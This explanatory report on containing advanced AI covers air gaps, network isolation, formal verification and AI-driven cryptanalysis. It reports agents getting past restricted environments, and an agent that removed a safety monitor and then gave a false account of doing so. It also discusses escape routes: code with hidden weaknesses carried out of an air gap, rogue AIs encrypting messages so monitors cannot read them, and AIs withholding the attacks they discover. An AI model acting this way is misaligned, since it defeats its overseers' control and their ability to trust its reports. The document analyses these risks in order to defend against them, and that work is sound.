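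This time detection was fast. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the alarm. A physical switch that cut the connection on any severe alert would have shortened the delay, but it would also interrupt an expensive training run whenever the alarm was false.

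### Training offline

On October 23 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access. Models now use a stored collection of web pages instead of the live web. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) presents the change as a response to the series of incidents. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier, according to The Vanguard USA.

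Training offline is much stricter than what OpenAI did before, but it falls short of an air gap. After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in the connections it kept. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the restrictions. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

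Data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, could replace some of these connections. Metrics and logs only have to travel outward, so a diode could carry them and an agent would receive nothing back. Authentication is harder because it requires messages in both directions, but a developer could run that service inside the isolated network.

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal. Its new design puts one layer of network restrictions around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster of computers, so an agent now has to defeat both. But both layers consist largely of configured software, and the search in October suggests that a capable agent can find flaws in many such components. OpenAI also relies on AI monitors to catch whatever gets past these layers. The Vanguard USA reports that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's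 most capable models, removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then gave a false account of what it had done.

None of these reports describes an AI crossing a full air gap, but none describes an air-gapped test of a comparable model either, so they are limited evidence for physical separation. The agents used routes that weaker forms of isolation leave open and that an air gap would have blocked.

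### Why people reopen the gap

Isolation adds expense and delay even when it works. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each type of work individually. It says the stricter standards have brought great cost and delays to its research. The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects air-gapping whole AI data centers to add heavy overhead.

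Governments have faced the same pressure. In 2008 a USB drive carried malware onto the US military's classified network, and the Pentagon banned such drives. It allowed limited use again in February 2010 because people still had to move files to places the network did not reach.

How practical isolation is depends on the work. Training can be heavily isolated, since developers can collect the data beforehand, and tests of dangerous abilities rarely need the live internet. But a service that answers millions of customers cannot be air-gapped from them. Agents that book travel, manage software or pay bills need two-way access to other companies' systems, and these are among the uses developers most want to sell.

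Isolated computers also miss routine software updates. ESET warns that an air gap "is not a silver bullet" and does not protect outdated systems or make up for careless employees. If the owner never installs updates, every known flaw remains, which makes an infected drive more dangerous. Installing them means carrying new software across the gap every few weeks. Checking each update on a separate computer reduces the risk but takes staff and time.

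Vaughan proposes disconnecting the controls of power grids and water systems from public networks and banning AI from the isolated side. He argues that an air gap protects against an AI outside it but not against one that the owner runs inside. The ban suits a pump controller, which worked without AI before. A laboratory that studies advanced models cannot follow it, because its isolated network exists for those models.

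Such a laboratory also has to let some results out. Suppose an air-gapped AI writes a repair for a widely used program, and an engineer carries the file out and publishes it. If the AI has hidden a weakness in the code, that weakness will spread to computers around the world even though the AI had no network connection. The laboratory can reduce this risk by releasing only things that people can check thoroughly, such as a yes-or-no answer or a short proof, but most of the work people want from an AI is longer and harder to check.

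## Whether proofs cover what an attacker would exploit

Some of the barriers that AI agents got past in 2026 failed because of flaws in ordinary software. Formal verification could strengthen isolation by proving that such flaws are absent. But a proof rules out only the flaws it covers, and an attacker can look for others. Researchers have been searching verified software for errors since at least 2011, and almost every error they have found was in something the proof did not cover.

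### A proof over every input

Suppose a program limits the speed of a pump. It receives a requested speed x, which is a whole number, and applies one rule:

If x > 100, return 100. Otherwise, return x.

The specification is that the program's result must never exceed 100. Testing cannot establish this, because the input x is a 64-bit number with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. A proof needs only two cases. If x is more than 100, the program returns 100. Otherwise it returns x, which is at most 100. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers any number an attacker might choose.

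The program is still dangerous. A request for −500 passes through unchanged, since it is less than 100, and might run the pump backward at five times its intended maximum speed. The proof is correct, but whoever wrote the specification forgot about negative numbers. A program that always returned 0 would also meet the specification, although the pump would never run. A better specification would require the result to lie between 0 and 100, and to equal x whenever x is already in that range. The program does not meet this one, and anyone trying to prove that it does would discover the mistake when the proof failed for negative values of x.

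Real specifications have similar gaps. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. One of its main theorems, reproduced in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. The size limit is a precondition. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that a proof of this kind covers all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions, and no others.

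The theorem that decompressing a file recovers the original data would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged. It applies only to files that the program compressed itself, so it does not cover an attacker's file that no correct compressor would produce. Lean's built-in rules against reading or writing outside a block of memory give some protection in that case, but they are a separate guarantee.

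### How a proof checker works

To a proof checker, a proof is a list of lines. Each line must be a basic fact that the logic accepts, a definition, or something that follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The proof about the pump looks roughly like this:

1. Either x > 100 or x ≤ 100. (Basic fact about numbers)
2. If x > 100, the result does not exceed 100. (From the program's rule)
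3. If x ≤ 100, the result does not exceed 100. (From the program's rule)
4. The result does not exceed 100. (By cases, from lines 1, 2 and 3)

Line 4 uses the rule that "A or B," "if A then C" and "if B then C" together give C. The checker compares the symbols in the lines with the pattern in the rule, which requires no judgment or knowledge of pumps. If an AI left out line 3, or wrote it about x < 100 instead of x ≤ 100, the lines would not fit the pattern and the checker would reject the proof. This is why *ShannonProver* (2026), which uses AI agents to write proofs about cryptography, can tolerate agents that hallucinate.

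In Lean, a small part of the code called the kernel checks proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so people can check the same proof with more than one, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The method also works for proofs far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organization that develops Lean said it had run the proof through the checker and had full confidence in it.

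Some popular verification tools lack such a small core. Dafny, Verus and F\* pass logical statements to an automatic solver such as Z3 and accept its answer. This saves a lot of work, but people then have to trust the solver, which is a large program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that the trusted computing base of EverCrypt, a verified library of cryptographic code, includes both F\* and Z3. The paper also notes that rewording a query without changing its meaning can change a solver's answer.

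### seL4, CompCert and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of memory and which devices. Researchers in Australia completed its first full proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The verification took roughly twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The verification uncovered 144 errors that testing had missed.

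The first proof showed that the C code meets its specification and never crashes. Researchers later proved properties of access control and information flow, which *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes as formal guarantees of confidentiality and integrity. A sandbox needs these guarantees. If they hold, a program confined to one compartment cannot read or change another's data without permission, however clever the program is. The guarantees assume that the processor works as described and do not cover leaks through timing.

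A proof about C code does not automatically cover the program that runs, because the compiler may introduce errors. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's behavior. It took about six person-years and 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. Most software is still built with unverified compilers. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats their errors as a threat to any guarantee proved about the source code. It used AI agents to write Rust programs that trigger bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components.

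The best test of verified separation against attackers came from HACMS, a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2012. One of its test vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a red team (a group hired to act as attackers) could easily take over the helicopter's computers. Engineers then rebuilt the system around seL4 and divided it into compartments. In 2015 they gave the red team control of the compartment that ran the camera software and six weeks to reach the flight controls from there, which the team failed to do.

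The red team started in much the same position as an AI in a sandbox, with full control of one compartment and good knowledge of the system. The engineers had verified only the parts that keep the rest separate, so an attacker could exploit any flaw in the camera software and gain only the camera. A proof about a few thousand lines can therefore limit the damage from a much larger amount of unverified code. But the attackers were a small team of people who worked for weeks, more than a decade ago, so the test gives no direct evidence about how the system would fare against an AI that can search for flaws much faster.

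### Where verified systems have failed

In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and checks whether different compilers translate them consistently. It found more than 325 errors in various compilers. Some were in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. The team spent about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations in CompCert's verified passes and found none.

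In another error, CompCert translated some programs into instructions containing a number too big for the space the processor provides. The proof was valid, but its description of the processor left out the size limit. Another tool caught the mistake before the programs could run.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected each system to its network and disks, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

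The test of lean-zip shows the same pattern with an AI as the attacker. In April 2026 a blogger told a Claude agent to look for vulnerabilities by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any cause a fault. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code had proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known flaws in other compression software. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

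It did find two flaws elsewhere. The more serious was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If a malicious file gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write past the end of that space, which is a classic way for an attacker to take control. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the error.

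The second flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A file with a false stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash.

AI-written software has also contained errors despite sound proofs, because the specifications left out properties that mattered. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The defects that survived included an encoder for post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to resist quantum computers) that worked for only one set of parameters, and a transposed key derivation that passed every check the prover required.

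A dispute over libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code, may be the main exception to the pattern. In February 2026 its developers wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a security consultancy, answered that it had found three. It said two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation wrongly describes as complete. This is the critic's account. If it is right about the third bug, users should run the proof checker themselves and look for missing steps.

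The table sorts these failures by where the flaw lay.

| Place | Failures |
|---|---|
| Specification | Three bugs in the distributed systems; the encoder and the key derivation in SPARK; two alleged errors in libcrux |
| Unverified part | CompCert's front end; 11 bugs in the distributed systems; lean-zip's archive reader |
| Trusted computing base | Lean's runtime; two bugs in the distributed systems' verification tools; CompCert's description of the processor |
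| The proof itself | One alleged gap in libcrux |

An attacker who knows which parts of a system have proofs can skip them and attack the rest. This makes the search easier for the attacker, but also for the defender, who can inspect the same remaining code first. The benefit is greatest when little code remains. The lean-zip test also shows that verified programs can share a weakness. The runtime error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so separately verified Lean programs that read untrusted files in the same way would all have failed against the same attack.

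### What AI attackers find without proofs

Linux, the kernel that runs Android phones and most cloud computers, has no comparable proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI used agents running on an unreleased model to search the kernel for vulnerabilities. The agents narrowed its more than 40 million lines of code to the 7% that an ordinary user can reach and that matters for security, and found 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. They eventually built working exploits, at an average cost of $1,279, for 948 separate vulnerabilities, each of which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

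That is about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines searched. At the same rate, a kernel the size of seL4 would contain about three, and an attacker would need only one. So being small would help a great deal but probably wouldn't be enough on its own. seL4 also has a proof that rules out whole classes of such flaws, including those that an unfamiliar technique would exploit. This matters because outside experts who reviewed a sample of OpenAI's exploits found ten techniques that were new to them.

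Nobody seems to have published a similar attack by a frontier model on seL4. The lean-zip test is the closest substitute, but it lasted less than a day and used a model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its hundred million runs covered a negligible fraction of possible inputs. The result fits with the proofs being right, but the proofs themselves are still the better reason to trust the verified code.

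### How far AI has cut the cost

At twenty person-years for 8,700 lines, verification was too expensive for nearly all software. In 2025, the vericoding benchmark tested how far AI could reduce this work by writing both the program and the proof. Tegmark reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of them. But Dafny, which had the highest rate, does not have the tiny checker that Tegmark describes as the basis for trusting AI-written code.

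He also says that success on an easier task, in which the AI only has to prove existing code correct, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures aren't directly comparable. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that 68% was the best score in the original study, while 96% is the share of tasks that at least one of several newer models solved. The best single model reached about 89%. The combined figure is still useful because a verifier can pick out whichever answer works, so someone willing to pay for every model could get close to 96%. The test mostly involves restoring missing hints in short programs, which is much easier than verifying an operating system.

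The gaps between models were large. On one set of 4,006 Lean tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the next best model 12.7%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the more recent evidence comes mainly from real projects:

- *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier AI systems built specially for proof proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, and that general coding agents such as Claude Code now do better.
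- In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, completed most of them.
- The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) built a new proof of a cryptographic library that Signal uses, without changing the code that runs. It had to include checks that stop the AI from weakening a specification or inventing an axiom.
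- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six person-years, but translating an existing proof is easier than finding one.

AI has made proofs less work to write, but not shorter. *SafeJIT* (2026) verified a program that translates code into machine instructions while that code is running. The program's 6,476 lines of C needed about 485,000 lines of proof across two types of processor, or 75 lines of proof for each line of code. The ratio was 45 in an earlier version and rose as the developers added features to make the program faster. For seL4's first proof, it was about 23. Nobody has to read the whole proof, but people have to keep it working whenever the code changes.

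### The proof of Signal's protocol

The largest AI-assisted verification of widely used software so far is Google DeepMind's work on Signal, announced on November 10, 2026. Signal's protocol encrypts messages in its own app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The DeepMind team verified the compiled form of libsignal, the code library that implements the protocol, so an unverified compiler could not undermine the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the work had three main parts:

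1. AI agents described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls behave.
2. People and agents wrote specifications of what the protocol should guarantee, and agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind it.
3. Agents produced another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled instructions match.

The agents also flagged about 1% of the material for people to review. The project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), but the total effort was greater because the team could build on existing proofs about parts of the protocol, as Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* notes. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes work with Signal that goes back to 2023. Earlier in 2026, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, in *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s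 Double Ratchet*, presented attacks on the design of one component, along with fixes and proofs of security. That kind of analysis covers the protocol's design, whereas DeepMind's proof also covers the code.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. It also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases. This test is a sensible precaution against empty specifications, like the one that a pump limiter returning only 0 would satisfy. It shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs, but not that they exclude bugs nobody has thought of.

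The proof does not cover everything an attacker could exploit. It assumes that the basic cryptographic functions are secure and does not verify their code. It covers conversations between two people but not group chats, according to Clubic. It does not cover the rest of the app or the phone, so it would not detect an altered version of Signal that secretly copied messages, as Tom's Hardware notes. An attacker who can already read the phone's screen could also get the messages without breaking the encryption.

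The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to prove. DeepMind's researchers say they put more effort into specifications than into proofs. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the total, but about three times as long as seL4's source code.

Lim and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. They focus on the rules for using a software library, such as opening a file before reading it and never reading it after closing it. A proof about the library usually assumes that other programs follow these rules. If an attacker can make calls in the wrong order, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. Lim and colleagues use agents to extract the rules from code and documentation, which can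 work only if someone has recorded them or the code makes them clear.

Easily produced proofs therefore help most with barriers whose job people can describe briefly. Gekker and colleagues suggest verifying a cap on an AI agent's outgoing data, and the core of that specification would be not much longer than the pump limiter's. Describing the machine is harder, but developers can reuse the description. DeepMind is releasing its specifications and proofs, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, so a team verifying a network gateway on the same type of processor might not have to start from nothing. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, still sees "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

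## Whether cryptography stays hard against AI mathematics

Google DeepMind's proof about Signal assumes that the cryptographic functions beneath the protocol are secure. Nobody has proved this for any widely used cipher or signature scheme. Their security depends on the assumption that certain computational problems are hard to solve, so an AI good enough at mathematics might break them without stealing a key or deceiving anyone. In 2026 AI models began to produce original research of this kind, and one result ended a signature scheme's chances of becoming a standard.

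### What a key can enforce

Cryptography offers three services that matter for containing an AI:

- Encryption keeps data secret. A thief who copies an encrypted model cannot run it without the key.
- A digital signature lets a machine check who approved a command. The machine stores a public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so an AI that reads everything on the machine still cannot forge a command.
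- A threshold scheme splits approval among several people, so that an action needs, say, any three of five officials.

A signature covers only the exact message the official signed. If the signed command "open the valve" carries no date or serial number, an AI can record it and send it again next year.

Even unbroken cryptography does not control how keyholders behave, and an AI may be able to deceive them. If a company gives an AI agent a key to pay bills, any fraudulent payments it makes will carry valid signatures. Cryptography also protects anyone who uses it, so two rogue AIs could encrypt their messages to each other, and a monitor could not read them.

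### Trying every key

The simplest attack on a cipher is brute force, trying every possible key. Intelligence helps very little, because the attacker learns nothing about the right key from trying a wrong one. The estimate by Wang and colleagues given earlier, about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key, depends on the speed of present processors, but physics also sets a limit that doesn't depend on that speed.

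The minimum energy for erasing a bit, mentioned earlier, is called Landauer's bound. It equals k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. An ordinary computer that counts through the keys must overwrite at least one bit for each, so for a 256-bit key it needs at least

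2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so just counting through the keys would take its whole output for about 3 × 10²⁰ years. Testing each key would take far more energy.

The same calculation for a 128-bit key gives about 3 terawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data center uses in four months. Landauer's bound is therefore too low to protect a 128-bit key, but the search is still impractical because real chips use far more energy than the bound requires. At 10⁻¹² joules per operation and one operation per key, it would use about three million years of the world's present electricity supply.

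A reversible computer could get around part of this calculation. It never discards information, so Landauer's bound does not apply to it, and in principle it could save energy by running slowly. Nobody has built one that could attempt such a search, and even a trillion machines that each tested a trillion keys per second would take about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to go through 2²⁵⁶ keys.

A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which searches N keys in about √N steps. That cuts a 256-bit search to 2¹²⁸ steps and a 128-bit search to 2⁶⁴. But the steps have to run one after another, so at a billion steps per second, 2⁶⁴ steps would take almost 600 years. A million quantum computers sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster. Keys of 256 bits would still have a large safety margin.

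### When a better method replaces counting

These sums hold only if the attacker has to try keys. A better algorithm can make the number of keys irrelevant.

Suppose a bank encrypts each message twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair would take 2¹¹² attempts. But an attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can do much better:

1. Encrypt the message under each of the 2⁵⁶ possible first keys and store the results.
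2. Decrypt the encrypted form under each possible second key until a result matches one in the store.
3. Use a second message to weed out accidental matches.

This takes about 2⁵⁷ operations instead of 2¹¹², at the price of a great deal of memory. Cryptographers call it a meet-in-the-middle attack.

Public-key schemes, which include digital signatures, give an attacker more mathematical structure to exploit. Wang and colleagues give three examples of well-established assumptions: that it is hard to factor large numbers, to compute discrete logarithms and to solve a related problem on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would solve all three problems quickly with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. Better algorithms are also reducing the size of the quantum computer an attacker would need. According to The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research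 Shrinks Timeline* (2026), Google announced a much improved attack on elliptic curves and proved that it had the attack without revealing it. The startup Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 quantum bits might be enough to break P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme.

Expert opinion is some evidence for a hardness assumption, but experts can share a mistake. Since 1999, computer scientists had widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company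 had checked the proof in Lean, but that outside experts had yet to review it. Anthropic published its own refutation hours later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Ryan Williams, one of the reviewers, asked OpenAI whether the result broke any encryption, and the company was reasonably sure that it did not.

### The attack on HAWK

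HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found with occasional human guidance.

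HAWK's secret key is a matrix B, and anyone can see the public key Q, which is B multiplied by a kind of mirror image of itself. To forge signatures, an attacker needs any matrix that produces the same Q. The best earlier attack looked for very short vectors (arrows between grid points) in blocks of d dimensions. A common estimate of the work is

2^(0.292 × d)

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, d was 211, which gives about 2⁶² operations. The new attack needs only 129 dimensions, or about 2³⁸. It works in three steps, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out in full:

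1. Compute a smaller lattice from the public key alone. One of its shortest vectors encodes a hidden symmetry of the original lattice.
2. Find that vector, using a method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers.
3. Use the symmetry to compute a working secret key.

Anthropic says the attack reduces the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that the paper's table does not contain the 2⁶⁴ figure and gives 2⁶² by the same method of counting. Either way, the attack is more than ten million times faster, and Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server.

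HAWK's designers had provided HAWK-256 as a target for attackers. The versions meant for use are still far too hard to break. Under a more detailed count, the number of operations needed falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. That number still grows exponentially with key size, so bigger keys would restore the lost security, but they would also make HAWK larger and slower, and its main attraction was that it was small and fast.

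Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, dates HAWK's withdrawal to July 29, the day after publication, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* confirms that the attack led the team to withdraw it. Ducas, a professor at Leiden, says that the design went "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency but that the mathematics behind it has not failed.

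The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. But much of the groundwork already existed. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry could halve the scheme's bits of security, so the remaining step was to find one. Van Gent now thinks that step was modest, and Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. The attack is therefore better evidence that AI can quickly close gaps between published results than that it can invent a new kind of mathematics. Closing such gaps would still be valuable to a rogue AI, since the literature probably contains many of them.

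AI has also helped to expose false alarms. In June four researchers proposed a different attack on HAWK, which would have been devastating if it worked. Saarinen used AI models to implement the attack within about two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. He traced the failure to one of the paper's unproved assumptions.

### Seven rounds of AES

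The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles the data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

Mythos improved a 2013 meet-in-the-middle attack on a seven-round version. At one stage, the older attack required guessing nine bytes of the key. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the partly encrypted data that does not depend on one of those bytes, so the attack no longer has to try that byte's 256 possible values. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further savings made the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall.

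The attack remains far from practical. The attacker would first have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, billions of times more data than all the world's computers can store. The improvement did not reduce that number. A rebalanced version, which trades some of the speed for less data, improves on the 2013 attack by a factor of only about 6.5, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected.

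How Mythos reached the result may matter more than the result itself. Its first runs ended in reports that the problem was too hard, and it made progress only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Safety testers who accepted the first answer would have underestimated the model. Mythos produced the attack in about a week, but Nasr and Carlini, the two Anthropic researchers responsible, spent nearly a month confirming it.

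### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One presents a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes keys smaller and computation faster. NIST chose this type of lattice for ML-KEM, its standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. Both are meant to replace schemes that quantum computers will break.

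The new algorithm is faster only asymptotically, meaning for sufficiently large problems. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack is much worse at the smaller size and much better at the larger one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use components of size 256. They reach higher security levels by adding more components, not by making them larger, which is where the new algorithm gains most.

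The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the amount of computation the attack needs as "galactic." The group has 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. It estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, but the group was counting operations. The group used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computation required, so its reassurance depends partly on AI.

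The group expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will reach practical systems. It also mentions separate attacks, run on ordinary computers, that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis against structured lattices. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, but they followed that purely theoretical result within about five weeks.

Anthropic reacted similarly. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower. The review group agrees that the findings of those three papers are meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices.

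Rumors of something much worse had circulated for days. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) recounts a Guardian report that AI companies were withholding findings that could undermine the security of the entire internet. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), an Anthropic engineer added to the speculation by posting a link to the review group's website. An unpublished result did exist, but it was less dangerous than rumored. There is no public evidence that anyone has a secret way to break a deployed system. But a rogue AI that found one would have strong reason to hide it, so published attacks can't tell us the limit of what AI can do.

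### Hybrids and replaceable schemes

The review group advises everyone to keep moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, for which US agencies have deadlines from 2030, and to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. Two computers might agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then mix both into a single key. An attacker would need both secrets to compute the key. Similarly, a controller could require two valid signatures made with different schemes.

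As with AI monitors, combining two schemes in a hybrid helps less if they tend to fail together, and a general improvement in AI mathematics could weaken both. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* counts three efforts, using different AI models, that made progress against three families of cryptography within two weeks in July. All three attacked weakened versions or unadopted designs, so they are a reason to expect some correlation between failures, but they don't show that all schemes will fail together. Hybrids also add code, which creates more chances for programming errors.

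The group also urges organizations to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. This is difficult for signatures. If a pump controller installs any update with a valid signature, an AI that learns to forge that kind of signature can send its own update before the owner does. Updates therefore need the most conservative signature scheme available.

Hash-based signatures are a good candidate for staying secure against AI mathematics. A hash function turns any input into a short scrambled value that nobody knows how to reverse. In the simplest version, the signer creates two random 256-bit numbers for each of the 256 bits in a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the matching bit is 0 or 1. Forging a signature on a different message would mean reversing the hash function. The signature is 8,192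 bytes, compared with 555 for HAWK. The signer can use each key only once, although newer designs allow many signatures.

### Which assumptions look strongest

Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, expects ciphers such as AES to hold up much better than public-key schemes. Cipher designers can combine many messy operations that are hard to untangle. Designers of public-key schemes need a problem that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, except for whoever holds the secret. People have found only a handful of these problems, and Green thinks too few experts have studied them to rule out better attacks. The July results fit his view, since they removed much of HAWK's claimed strength but did not weaken full AES.

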